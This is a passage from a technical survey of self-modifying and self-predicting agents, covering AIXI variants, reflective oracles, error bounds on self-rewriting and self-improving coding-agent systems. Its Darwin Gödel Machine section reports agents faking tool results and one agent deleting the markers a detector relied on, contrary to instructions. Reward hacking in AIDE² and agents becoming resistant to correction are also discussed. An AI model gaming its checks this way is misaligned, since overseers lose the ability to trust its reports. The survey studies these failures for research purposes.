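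The first sum runs over the pairs the program might output, and the second runs over the possible next observations o′. The first sum is needed because the program may choose its output at random. The universal mixture ρ gives the probability of each observation, u is the utility function, and γₜ is the weight of the current step. The optimal agent is the initial program with the highest value before the first interaction.

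At every step, the policies of Everitt and colleagues receive the whole history, but this program receives only one observation. It can retain information only by writing it into the next program, so even ordinary learning changes the code.

Self-rewriting can help when computation is limited. Suppose the memory holds 1,000 bits, and the program uses 600 of them for a procedure that identifies which of many environments it is in. Once the procedure has finished, the program's successor can delete it and use the 600 bits for a better strategy. A program that could not rewrite itself would have to fit both the procedure and the strategy into 1,000 bits permanently. Similarly, if each interaction allows c computing steps, a calculation that needs 3c steps can be spread over three interactions, with each program storing the partial result in the next.

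The definition specifies which initial program is best but gives no way to find it, because comparing programs requires their expected utility under ρ, which no computer can calculate exactly. The best program is itself computable, since it is one of the finitely many ordinary programs of at most l bits. Orseau and Ring therefore call the definition uncomputable and its solution computable.

Successors are judged only in this choice, which is made from outside the program. The winning program need not compare possible successors, or even contain the utility function. A self-improving machine would have to decide whether a rewrite is an improvement, and the definition leaves open how a program with limited computation should do this.

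### Small errors that grow

A machine that judges its own rewrites with limited computation will sometimes be slightly wrong. Tětek and colleagues calculate how much such errors can reduce performance in the model of Everitt and colleagues, where each action names the next policy. They consider four kinds of imperfect agent. An ε-optimizer makes choices worth up to ε less than the best one. The other three maximise perfectly, but one has a slightly wrong utility function, another has wrong beliefs about the environment, and the third has too small a discount factor.

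Only the ε-optimizer can get worse over time. By their Theorem 7, if it starts within ε of the best possible value, then its expected loss at step t, compared with going back to its initial policy, is at most

min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

This loss is measured from step t onwards and is not discounted back to step 1. The first term grows exponentially because the agent only has to keep its loss small after discounting to step 1, which makes distant losses tiny. The second term is the most utility any agent can still earn.

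With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, an agent can earn at most 10. The bound on its loss is 0.01 at step 1, about 0.1 at step 23 and about 1 at step 45, and it reaches the full 10 at step 67. Some agents do lose this much. Suppose working is worth 1 per step and idling is worth 0. An agent might work for 66 steps through a chain of successors, the last of which idles forever. Discounted to the first step, the loss is 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.0096, which is within the permitted error. At step 67, the agent loses everything it could still have earned. With γ = 0.5, the same ε allows a total loss at step 9.

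A fixed policy that counted its steps and stopped after 66 would do just as badly. The comparison with agents that cannot modify themselves therefore assumes a fixed policy that stays within ε of the best in every situation. Self-modification adds the danger that an agent will replace such a policy with one that does not meet this standard.

The bound also limits only the average loss, so an unlucky agent can lose far more. An agent with ε = 0.01 may accept a successor that idles forever if a red light comes on, since naming it lowers expected utility by only 0.006. If the light comes on, the agent loses all its future utility.

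The three agents with flawed knowledge are perfect maximisers by their own standards, so by Theorem 16 their successors are just as good by those standards. Their losses do not grow. For γ = 0.9 and an error of ε = 0.01, the loss at any step is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) = 0.2 if the utility function is wrong, and at most 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)), or about 1.65, if the beliefs are wrong.

A loss that does not grow can still be very large, especially for an impatient agent. Suppose the correct discount factor is 0.99 but the agent uses 0.9, and it must choose between full utility for only the next seven steps and full utility at every step after them. It values the first option at 5.2 and the second at 4.8, so it takes the first. The options are worth 6.8 and 93.2 under the correct factor.

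These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every ε-optimizer deteriorates. They assume that the agent can make any rewrite at any time and that nobody can correct it. The loss in discounted utility, measured from the first step, never exceeds ε, so designers who care only about discounted utility need not worry. The result matters to designers who care about the distant future and added discounting only to make planning manageable. An agent aware of its own imprecision might try to rewrite itself less often, but Tětek and colleagues note that its reasoning about this would contain the same errors.

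### When rewriting undermines learning

Tětek and colleagues fix the size of the error in advance. When a machine judges rewrites from limited data, its error may have no such limit, because a rewrite can change how well the data predict anything beyond themselves. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, call this the "utility-learning tension", in which a change can raise the agent's utility on the evidence it has while weakening its ability to learn.

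In their example, an agent learns to label numbers between −1 and 1 as positive or negative using the sign of a polynomial, and it can rewrite itself to use polynomials of a higher degree. Raising the degree never makes the best fit to the data worse, so each increase may look attractive. But a polynomial of degree 19 can fit any labels on 20 different numbers, even labels from coin tosses. Once the agent has reached that degree, a perfect fit to 20 examples is no evidence that it will label the next number correctly.

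Statisticians measure this flexibility by the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of examples that a family of rules can fit however they are labelled. For polynomials of degree d in one variable, it is d + 1. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying agent has a learning guarantee for every possible distribution of data if and only if the set of all the rules it could reach has finite VC dimension. Limiting each version of the agent is not enough, because an agent that considers one rule at a time always has a family with VC dimension 0, yet it can fit any data if it can rewrite itself to use any rule.

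In the model, the agent modifies itself only after proving that the change will immediately raise its utility, but such changes can still destroy the guarantee. The theorem that shows this happening step by step assumes a utility function with an explicit bonus for greater flexibility. Without the bonus, an agent might stop modifying itself once it fits its data perfectly.

An agent that loses the guarantee may still learn. AIXI has no guarantee of this kind, because its mixture includes environments that fit any finite history, but it learns by giving simpler environments more weight. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern neural networks often do much better than worst-case bounds predict, but they argue that an agent that keeps enlarging its family of rules cannot count on this continuing.

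Under their proposed Two-Gate rule, an agent accepts a rewrite only if it passes two tests. First, the new version must stay within a family of rules whose VC dimension is capped in advance according to the amount of data. Second, its error on data held back from training must fall by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the largest likely difference between a measured error and the true one. Since the old and new measurements could both be off by ε, a fall of 2ε + τ means that the true error has very probably fallen by at least τ. This also limits the number of rewrites. If the error starts at 0.30, the best rule within the cap has an error of 0.10 and τ is 0.02, the agent can make at most ten rewrites.

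The guarantee requires data drawn independently from an unchanging source, and nobody has a reliable measure of flexibility for something as complicated as a coding agent. The rule also needs protection from the agent, which might gain utility by weakening it. Wang and colleagues suggest making the rule unchangeable, enforcing it from outside the agent, or guarding it with another rule of the same kind, but they do not claim to have solved the resulting regress.

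*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the idea to human correction. Feedback from trainers is a learning signal, so if an agent rewrites itself in ways that make it resistant to later updates, the feedback stops having an effect. This would happen even if the agent were not trying to protect its goals.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Engineers who build self-improving programs mostly test rewrites because useful proofs about large programs are hard to find. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) applies this approach to coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to edit software. A coding agent is itself software, so it can edit its own code. The researchers assume that agents that are better at programming are also better at rewriting themselves.

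The system starts with one simple agent, which has a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and overwriting files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent studies its own test logs, suggests a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The system then tests the copy on programming tasks, starting with 10 and adding more if it does well. Any copy that still works and can edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

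After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of its tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to edit parts of a file instead of replacing all of it, and to attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt.

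These gains carried over to another language model and another set of tasks. The SWE-bench run used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the researchers replaced it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent scored 19% and the evolved agent scored 59.5%. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot.

Zhang and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, the original agent wrote every modification, so the system could not benefit from better rewriters, and progress soon levelled off. In the second, each working version replaced the last instead of joining an archive, and a bad rewrite made later improvement harder. The best agent on SWE-bench had ancestors that scored worse than their parents. A realistic agent in the sense of Everitt and colleagues would choose a lower-scoring successor only if it foresaw the later improvement, whereas the archive lets the system find that improvement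 by trial.

In another experiment, the system gamed its evaluation. The language model sometimes wrote a fake tool call and result, such as a report that all tests had passed, without running anything. The researchers wanted agents that prevented this. To detect it, they had the program insert markers in its log whenever it really used a tool, then checked whether the model copied these markers into its own text. One agent got a perfect score of 2.0 after two rewrites by removing the code that logged the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The model could still invent tool results, but the check could no longer detect them. Another agent scored 1.67 without cheating.

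The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and found that gaming was more common when the code was visible. Removing the markers resembles using Ring and Orseau's delusion box, since it falsifies what the evaluation measures. But it does not require an agent that plans to deceive anyone, because a system that keeps whatever scores well will keep such a rewrite however it came about.

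### Systems from 2026

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites an agent that does machine-learning research. To make gaming harder, the system shows the agent a public score while it works on a task, but judges each rewrite by a separate score on hidden data. It accepts a rewrite only if the new agent beats the best hidden score so far, with the same budget for each task.

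In an eight-day run, AIDE² accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites, and the hidden score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that human engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final agent also matched or beat the human-made one on four benchmarks that were not used for selection, including one on weather forecasting, so it is unlikely that the gains were only lucky scores among many attempts.

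The researchers had agents speed up small pieces of graphics-processor code, then put the results into real training programs to see whether the code was still faster. The rate of reward hacking also fell, from 55% for the first agent to 32% for the last, although nobody had selected for this and the researchers do not know which rewrites caused it.

In the main run, however, the human-made agent wrote all the changes, not the research agent itself. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran an "ignition test", in which an agent from the middle of the run took over the rewriting. After three runs of 50 steps each, the average score was 0.780, compared with 0.782 when the human-made agent did the rewriting. Three runs are too few to tell the two apart, so the experiment shows that a program can find better research agents, but not that those agents are better at improving themselves.

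Noise causes a problem similar to the one in Theorem 7. If a worse agent gets a lucky score, every later rewrite starts from that agent.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changed where the ideas for rewrites come from. Earlier systems usually based each rewrite on a single failed attempt. This one can also compare an agent's attempts at several tasks, or borrow from an agent in another line of descent that tried the same task. The *Huxley-Gödel Machine* instead changed how parents are chosen, judging each agent by how well its descendants perform. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the central theorem of the *Huxley-Gödel Machine* is that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of this measure could imitate Schmidhuber's original machine. In practice, the system has to estimate that value from the descendants produced so far.

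*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 56.7% on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks and the Mendel version scored 78.3%. The two used different language models, so the scores do not show which search method is better.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a system can improve its ability to improve. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure turned test results into instructions for the next rewrite. A hyperagent can edit this procedure too, which should help when being good at a task does not make an agent good at programming.

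The hyperagents' test score for predicting whether a conference accepted a paper rose from 0 to 0.71, while the unmodified Darwin Gödel Machine stayed at 0. The hyperagents' score also stayed at 0 with the rewriting procedure frozen or without an archive. But the first agent scored 0 only because it did not give its answers in the required format, so part of the gain came from fixing that. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the task scored 0.59, and the difference from 0.71 was not statistically significant.

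The researchers then moved evolved hyperagents to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and froze the part that writes changes. After 50 rounds, the score had risen by 0.63. The gain was 0.62 when they moved only the part that writes changes, 0.10 when they moved only the part that solves tasks, and 0 for the original agent. The hyperagents had evidently acquired some general skill at rewriting, such as keeping a record of which changes had worked. Earlier experience may mainly make improvement faster, though. In runs of 200 rounds with all parts editable, hyperagents that started from scratch reached 0.61 and those with earlier experience reached 0.64, again not a significant difference.

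All of these systems keep some parts out of the agents' reach:

| System | What the rewrites can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | the agent's prompts, tools and workflow | language model, archive, choice of parents, procedure for suggesting changes, tests |
| Hyperagents (main experiments) | the same, and the procedure for suggesting changes | language model, choice of parents, tasks, tests |
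| AIDE² (main run) | the research agent's search method, memory and prompts | language models, the agent that writes the changes, selection rule, tasks, budgets |

The original Gödel machine could rewrite even its proof searcher. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), however, counts the Darwin Gödel Machine's language model and test feedback as outside resources. This is close to Orseau and Ring's setup, in which something outside the program judges which program is best, but the Darwin Gödel Machine compares programs by running them on a sample of tasks.

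In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) argue that a frozen language model eventually puts a ceiling on improvement. Until then, an agent can keep improving if rewriting its tools and tests widens the set of changes it can reach. If that set stays the same, returns diminish, and adding more agents only means reaching the ceiling sooner. This conflicts with the cap that Wang and colleagues recommend, since the available tests may no longer reliably evaluate a wider set of changes.

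## Agents that predict their own actions

The realistic agents of Everitt and colleagues know from the start how each possible successor would behave. An agent without this knowledge could try to learn it from its history, which contains its past actions as well as its percepts. Its input and output channels stay fixed, but it is uncertain about what it will do later. AIXI has no such uncertainty, because it plans as if it will take the best action at every later step.

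### Joint AIXI

In AIXI's usual mixture, each program reads the agent's actions and outputs percepts. Wyeth and Hutter study a variant called joint AIXI, in which each program outputs the whole history, including the actions. A program can therefore gain weight by predicting the agent's actions as well as its percepts.

Suppose two programs have equal weight. Under the first, the agent presses red 90% of the time and both buttons give a reward of 1. Under the second, it presses red 10% of the time and both buttons give 0. With AIXI's usual mixture, pressing a button is no evidence about which program is right, so both buttons have an expected reward of 0.5. For joint AIXI, pressing red is evidence for the first program by nine to one, so the expected reward is 0.9 for red and 0.1 for blue. Joint AIXI therefore presses red, even though the choice of button doesn't affect the reward under either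 program.

Researchers had usually assumed that joint AIXI would fail, but nobody had proved it. Wyeth and Hutter examined a very simple environment that copies the agent's action, which is 0 or 1, and returns it as a reward, which is the only percept. AIXI's usual mixture learns to predict these rewards whatever the agent does. If the copying program has a weight of 2⁻²⁰, the mixture gives the true sequence of percepts, however long, a probability of at least 2⁻²⁰. It can therefore give the true next percept a probability of 1/2 or less at most 20 times.

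The joint mixture has no such limit. For some sequences of actions, the probability it gives to the correct next percept keeps falling short of 1 by at least a fixed amount, so the probability it gives to the whole true sequence of percepts tends to zero.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that if the joint mixture's probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, the probability of the right percept tends to 1 in every deterministic environment that AIXI considers, for every sequence of actions. For example, if the right percept has a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.01, rescaling raises the first to 0.6/0.61, or about 0.98. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to random environments, but the question is open.

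The original mixture therefore does not come to favour the wrong percept in the copying environment. The shortfall is missing probability, which comes from programs that predicted the latest actions well but then produce no percept. If missing probability means death, as Martin and colleagues propose, an agent using this mixture would keep assigning some probability to its own death in an environment that only copies it.

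The failure result also assumes that an adversary chooses the actions. No program can generate the misleading sequence, and joint AIXI may never choose it. In the copying environment, the agent earns most by always choosing 1. If it did so from some step onwards, a program would predict its whole history, and the mixture would learn the pattern. Wyeth and Hutter therefore do not know whether joint AIXI would behave well in reasonable environments.

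They also describe a mixture that weights each program only by how well it predicts the percepts, given the actions. Up to a constant factor, this mixture predicts at least as well as AIXI's usual one, so it cannot fail in the copying environment. However, it does not use the agent's past actions as evidence about which program is right.

### Why AIXI is not one of its own hypotheses

Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case because they have no useful guarantee about the agent's actions. AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in its mixture. A program can approximate each environment's probabilities from below, with estimates that never fall. Finding AIXI's action requires knowing which of two actions is ultimately worth more, and the order of their estimated values may change at any time.

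The usual learning theorems require a "grain of truth", a condition that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced in game theory in 1993. The agent must give positive weight to the process that generates its history. If it does, its predictions converge to the true probabilities. When an agent predicts its own actions as well as its percepts, that process includes the agent itself, not just its environment.

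To include itself among its hypotheses, an agent needs a list that already contains the agents that are optimal given that list. Simply adding the agent to its own list does not work, as Meulemans and colleagues explain for the similar case of two agents that predict each other. Adding the first agent's policy to the second agent's list changes the second agent's beliefs, and so may change its best policy. The first agent's list may not contain this new policy, and adding it there changes the first agent's best policy, and so on.

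### Reflective oracles

A reflective oracle makes such a list possible. It is a hypothetical device that can tell whether a machine produces a given output with probability greater than p, even when the machine itself consults the oracle. The oracle answers correctly unless the probability is exactly p, in which case it may answer at random.

The oracle's random answers prevent a contradiction. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, describe a machine that queries the oracle about whether its own probability of producing a certain output is greater than 1/2, then does the opposite of what the answer suggests. A definite "yes" would make the probability 0 and a "no" would make it 1, so either answer would be false. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the probability is exactly 1/2, and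 the oracle has not broken any rule. If the threshold were 0.7 instead, the oracle would have to answer "no" 70% of the time.

A machine can find any of these probabilities to any precision by querying the oracle. The first query tests whether the probability is above 1/2, and the second tests whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the first answer. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten queries locate the probability to within about 0.001.

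The agent can also use the oracle to choose between actions. Suppose pressing a red button is worth 0.8 and pressing a blue one is worth 0.6. The agent describes a machine that outputs 1 with a probability of 1/2 plus half the difference in value, or 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and asks the oracle whether this probability is more than 1/2. The oracle answers yes, so the agent presses red. If the buttons are worth the same, the oracle may answer at random, but either choice is equally good. Ties, which were one of the obstacles to computing AIXI, therefore cause no trouble here.

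Researchers at MIRI used this idea to construct reflective AIXI. Its mixture contains every machine that can consult the oracle. Reflective AIXI is itself such a machine, so its hypotheses include environments that contain another reflective AIXI. A program that keeps revising its answers can approach some reflective oracles in the limit, and can therefore approach reflective AIXI in the same way. Wyeth and Hutter consider this a better result than anyone has shown for AIXI.

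The oracle assigns the missing probability of machines that never produce an output to the possible outputs. The oracle's definition does not specify how this probability is divided among them. The resulting mixture has no missing probability that could represent death.

When several agents predict each other, they must share one oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for real agents, but more sensible for a single agent that models both itself and its environment.

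### Self-AIXI

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt, Hutter and others proposed in 2023, uses predictions of its own actions to plan. It has one mixture over environments and another over policies, and the second mixture represents its uncertainty about which policy it is following. To evaluate an action, it assumes it will take that action now and then behave as the second mixture predicts. It takes the action with the highest value.

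Self-AIXI predicts its own later actions, so its formula has a maximum only at the present step. At each later step, it averages over the actions it might take, whereas AIXI takes another maximum. For the robot that can work or overclock its processor, AIXI valued working at 1.5 and overclocking at 1.8. If Self-AIXI predicts that it will press the red button with probability q after overclocking, it values overclocking at only 0.8 + q, so it chooses to work whenever q is less than 0.7. A realistic agent would know that q is 0, while Self-AIXI can learn this from its past actions after overclocking.

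An agent that looks only one step ahead can still come to plan many steps ahead. At first, it chooses the best action given a poor prediction of its later behaviour. As it learns that it always chooses this way, its predictions begin to reflect this. Choosing the best action while predicting that it will act as a one-step planner afterwards amounts to planning two steps ahead. Once it has learned to predict its two-step planning, it is in effect planning three steps ahead, and so on.

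Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI in this way, but their proof had gaps. It assumed that the mixture over policies includes Self-AIXI's own policy, without giving an example of such a mixture. Wyeth and colleagues supplied one using reflective oracles. The proof also assumed that the agent's predictions are "reasonable off-policy", which roughly means that the agent does not badly underestimate itself in situations it has never entered.

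### One mixture for the agent and its world

Self-AIXI updates its beliefs about its policy only on actions, and its beliefs about the environment only on percepts. Meulemans and colleagues replace the two mixtures with a single mixture over "universes", hypotheses that each generate both the agent's actions and its percepts, as in joint AIXI. They construct such agents that satisfy the grain-of-truth condition, so the failure in the copying environment does not arise.

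A single mixture lets the agent reason that similar agents behave similarly. Suppose it plays one round of a game in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Cooperating earns 1 more than defecting if the other player is an exact copy that will make the same choice, but 1 less if the other player chooses independently, whatever that player does. The agent should therefore cooperate if it gives a probability above 1/2 to playing against a copy.

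Meulemans and colleagues prove that a universal mixture always contains some connection of this kind between the agent and its environment. A universe with two similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with two unrelated agents, so it gets more weight. This partly answers Bensinger's objection that AIXI cannot draw conclusions about a class of minds that includes its own. An agent that saw robots like itself malfunction near a magnet could expect to malfunction there too.

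An agent with separate beliefs can sometimes behave the same way for a different reason. In repeated play, it may hypothesise that its environment copies its actions, and conclude that cooperating causes the other player to cooperate. This hypothesis is false, as is the hypothesis in Newcomb's problem that a machine fills the box after the choice, but it predicts the right percepts.

Wyeth argues that Self-AIXI, which uses separate mixtures for its policy and its environment, differs little from an agent with one joint mixture when both use a reflective oracle. The two designs then give every history the same probability, up to a constant factor. So Self-AIXI can approximately learn that its policy and environment are connected, and the agent with one mixture can learn that they are not. The constant matters most when there is little evidence, as in a single game against a copy, where the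 starting weights determine what the agent does.

Meulemans and colleagues also propose the reflective universal inductor as an alternative to the reflective oracle. It answers questions about the mixture's predictions, such as whether the probability that the next bit is 1 is greater than p, and the mixture includes machines that can ask such questions. It does not distribute the missing probability of machines that stop, but it requires all agents that use it to have the same starting weights. Each agent can also ask only a limited number of questions per action, so it can plan only a finite number of steps ahead.

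### Radiation and corrupted actions

Predicting its own actions is useful to an agent when something may interfere with them. Wyeth's example, which Samuel Alexander suggested, is a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its circuits and make it misbehave.

Suppose the robot chooses a room every morning. Cleaning the safe room is worth 4. Cleaning the radioactive room is worth 10, but half the time radiation makes the robot knock over a barrel there instead, which is worth -10. Entering the radioactive room is therefore worth 0 on average. AIXI can learn exactly how bad it is to knock over a barrel, but its formula assumes it will take the best action at the next step, which in the radioactive room is cleaning. AIXI therefore values that room at 10 and chooses it every morning.

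An environment could account for the fault in the earlier case of the swapped arms, but whether one can do so here depends on which action the history contains. If the history records the command that AIXI's rule selected, AIXI can learn that the command to clean often leads to a spill in that room. If it records what the robot did, AIXI appears to have decided to knock over the barrel, and it expects to decide differently next time.

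Wyeth describes such interference with a corruption function, which takes the history and the selected action and returns the action that the robot carries out. Wyeth and Hutter's remedy, hardened AIXI, recalculates at every step which actions its own rule selected, so it can treat the corruption as part of the environment. In the example, it would learn that its command to clean fails half the time in the radioactive room, value that room at 0, and choose the safe one. If a fault always swapped two buttons, it would learn to select the blue button in order to press the red one.

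Hardened AIXI still assumes that its rule selects every later action, even if something else changes the action afterwards. If a blow would permanently replace its program, the agent can predict this only as the start of a period in which its selections have no effect. This prediction is enough to make it avoid the blow if it can learn what the new program would do.

Wyeth's newer proposal, self-reflective AIXI, doesn't need this patch. It uses a single mixture over machines with a reflective oracle and, like Self-AIXI, looks one step ahead. After a few mornings in the radioactive room, it predicts that it will knock over the barrel half the time, so it values the room at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0. It can do this without identifying the cause, which could be radiation, a software bug or its own bad judgement.

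The agent does less well when the buttons are swapped, because it evaluates the actions that the robot carries out. If it wants to press red, it selects red, and the fault makes the robot press blue. Wyeth considers selecting red a fairly reasonable answer, because a decision theory should identify the action an agent wants to take if it is in control.

The agent does better when the selected action has no influence on what the robot does, because every selection is then equally good. It also does better when there is only a small and equal chance of switching to any other action, because the action it wants is then also the best one to select. Wyeth also argues that if every action always keeps some minimum chance of occurring, the agent's estimates approach the true value of each action, given how it will really behave afterwards. This requires that a machine with the oracle could compute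 the environment, the agent's policy and the corruption.

### Sink or swim

An agent that doubts its later self may also reject a good plan. In an example that Wyeth credits to a researcher called Diffractor, an agent wants to get from one island to another. It is an excellent swimmer, but after jumping in it could choose to sink and drown.

Suppose reaching the other island is worth 1, staying is worth 0.6 and drowning is worth 0. AIXI assumes it will choose to swim once it has jumped, so it values jumping at 1 and jumps. If a one-step planner gives itself a probability q of swimming, it values jumping at q. When q is 0.5, it stays, because staying is worth 0.6. It would have swum if it had jumped, since swimming is the better choice once it is in the water, but it never learns this because it never jumps.

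This agent stays on the island, and the robot stays out of the radioactive room, because each doubts that it will choose well after the next step. The robot has seen itself fail, but the swimmer has never jumped, so it has no experience either way. Under the assumption that predictions are reasonable off-policy, the swimmer can in effect predict that it would swim if it jumped.

Meulemans and colleagues proved that this can happen to agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead, including Self-AIXI, which plans one. For each such agent, there is a computable environment and a programming language in which the agent never comes to act optimally, even judged by its own beliefs. The language matters because it determines the measured length of each hypothesis. The agent's mixture satisfies the grain-of-truth condition, so its predictions of what it will actually experience converge. It is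 mistaken only about what would happen if it acted differently. The proof picks a language that produces the failure, so it does not show how often the failure would occur with an ordinary language.

Planning further ahead helps, because a two-step planner chooses both the jump and the first stroke. It jumps if one stroke is enough. But if it could also choose to sink at any of the next ten strokes, it would again have to predict its later behaviour. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent avoids the problem, and comes to act nearly optimally by its own beliefs, if its planning horizon grows without limit and its estimates become more accurate over time.

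But a longer horizon brings back AIXI's mistake about radiation. A two-step planner takes a maximum over its actions inside the radioactive room, so it values the room at 10 and goes in. As the horizon grows, the agent assumes it controls more of its later actions, whether or not it does. Wyeth sees an inherent trade-off in the length of the horizon.

### The broken theorem on self-trust

Wyeth hoped that a one-step planner would act well if it mostly trusted itself. This is true of an agent that perfectly predicts what its own rule will choose, even after actions it would not take. Such an agent takes the best action at the last step that matters. At the step before, it correctly predicts that choice, so it again takes the best action. The same argument applies to every earlier step.

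The theorem was meant to cover an agent that is nearly certain of the truth, which consists of its environment and its own decision rule. Suppose the true environment is deterministic and the agent gives the truth a weight of at least 1 − δ. The theorem stated that, for any loss ε, a small enough δ would keep the agent within ε of the best possible value.

Wyeth later marked the theorem as broken. The proof assumes that the agent's estimates are nearly as high as the value of the best available plan, but the agent may underestimate actions it would not take. Wyeth does not think the theorem is true as stated, though a "cooperative" oracle might allow a repair.

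The swimmer example shows how near-complete trust can fail. Suppose the agent gives 99% weight to the hypothesis that it follows its own rule and stays on the island, and 1% to a hypothesis in which it jumps and sinks. To evaluate jumping, it has to suppose that it jumps. The first hypothesis gives jumping a probability of zero, so only the second remains, and the agent expects to drown. It therefore stays, which confirms what it was 99% sure of. It gets 0.6 when it could have had 1, and raising the 99% to 99.99% would not change the result.

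An agent that reads its own source code might become almost certain of its future decisions. It would then have to evaluate actions it is almost certain it won't take. Wyeth points out that the agent's mixture never gives any finite history a probability of exactly zero, so the calculation always has an answer. But that answer may depend on hypotheses with very little weight, and Wyeth leaves open how the agent would behave.

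Kim and Lee come closest to a repair by adding exploration. Their version of Self-AIXI takes a random action with a small probability τ and otherwise chooses as the original does. If its mixtures contain a grain of truth, then in every environment it considers, its expected future reward eventually stays within some ε of the best possible, where ε depends on τ. The proof does not assume that the agent's off-policy predictions are reasonable.

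Exploration works because the agent eventually tries every action. With τ = 0.1 and two possible actions, each action has a probability of at least 0.05 at every step, and each sequence of three actions at least 0.05³, or 1/8,000. The agent's error in predicting what follows such a sequence can therefore be at most about 8,000 times its average error on the path it actually follows. That average error tends to zero, so the error for each such sequence does too. The swimmer will eventually jump at random, find itself in the water, and most probably swim.

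This does not show that an agent can act well because it believes it will, which is what Wyeth's theorem was meant to establish. The guarantee also compares the agent only with the best it could do from its present situation, so a swimmer that has randomly chosen to sink meets the standard if nothing it could now do would be better. Finally, the guarantee requires the agent to keep exploring forever, but an agent that can edit its own program might choose to stop exploring.

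Kim and Lee's main agent, AIQI, uses its record of past actions and rewards to predict how much reward will follow each action. It has no model of its environment. It learns the value of taking each action and then behaving as it usually does. If a different policy generated the record, AIQI learns to choose the action that would be best if that policy chose all the later ones. Kim and Lee prove that it can then remain far from optimal in environments that AIXI would master from the same record. An agent that has just changed its decision rule would have a similar problem at first, because its old rule produced the record.

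### What unlimited computation leaves out

An agent that predicts its own actions can value an upgrade in a way that AIXI's formula does not allow. For example, the slow robot runs out of time and presses blue, but would press red with a faster processor. If its history contains examples of both, a one-step planner can predict that it will press blue without the upgrade and red with it. The faster processor is then worth an extra reward of 1.

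The planners in these theorems, however, have an oracle and make every choice in a single step of the model, no matter how much computation it takes. A real robot would have to compute its predictions on the same slow processor that makes it press blue, and none of the theorems covers that case. Wyeth and Hutter therefore regard unlimited computation as a serious limitation of reflective AIXI, and say it is not clear how such an agent would treat recursive self-improvement.

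Wyeth tried to get around this by imagining an AIXI-like agent that sends a few bits of advice to a reasoner with limited computing power. This led to little of interest because the adviser was too powerful. An agent that can compute anything has no use for a calculator or a page of notes, so its choices do not show when a limited agent should use them. Abram Demski calls this the scratchpad problem. He largely convinced Wyeth that the theory of AIXI cannot directly explain how to reason with limited resources.

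Wyeth still thinks that some problems, such as radiation corrupting an agent's actions, have little to do with limited computation, so idealised agents can help to explain them. But every agent inside a computationally limited universe is itself limited. One could study what increasingly powerful agents converge to, though Wyeth warns that the answer may depend on how fast their computing power grows relative to their environment's.

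## Models that remove the channels

A real agent has only as much computing power as its universe supplies. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring try to build this limit into the definition of an agent. They start with a resource-bounded agent that still has private memory and two channels. To remove these, they first move the agent's memory into the environment, then let the environment do the agent's computing too.

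### Moving the memory into the environment

A space-embedded agent proposes its next program, the environment installs either that program or another, and an infinitely fast outside machine runs the installed program. This works as in Ring and Orseau's earlier model, except that the environment now also holds the agent's memory.

The agent no longer needs separate actions and observations. To move an arm, the program writes a command into its own memory, where the environment can read it. To deliver a camera image, the environment writes the image into the same memory. The program that the agent proposes therefore serves as its action, and the program that the environment installs serves as its percept.

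Let h be the record of all programs and proposals before step t, and let h′ be the same record with the current program πₜ and its proposal π′ added. The value of the current program is

V(πₜ, h) = Σ πₜ(π′) × Σ ρ(πₜ₊₁ | h′) × [γₜ u(h′, πₜ₊₁) + V(πₜ₊₁, h′)]

The first sum averages over the proposals the program might make. The second averages over the programs the environment might install, with probabilities from ρ, the designers' model of the environment. As before, u is the utility function and γₜ is the weight of the step. The last term is the value of the program the environment installs, even if the agent proposed a different one.

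This formula avoids the overclocking robot's mistake. If a program writes the command to overclock, the environment installs the scrambled program, which presses the blue button. Without discounting, the original program is worth 0.8 + 0 = 0.8, while a program that works and then presses red is worth 1.5.

The model ρ can also include people who give the agent new sensors or more efficient code, so the agent could in principle predict its own upgrades. Orseau and Ring say that AIXI, AIXItl and the Gödel machine cannot do this. They concede that a Gödel machine could accept outside code if it could verify a proof that the code was better, but they consider this a restricted form of outside modification.

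### Why no agent is best everywhere

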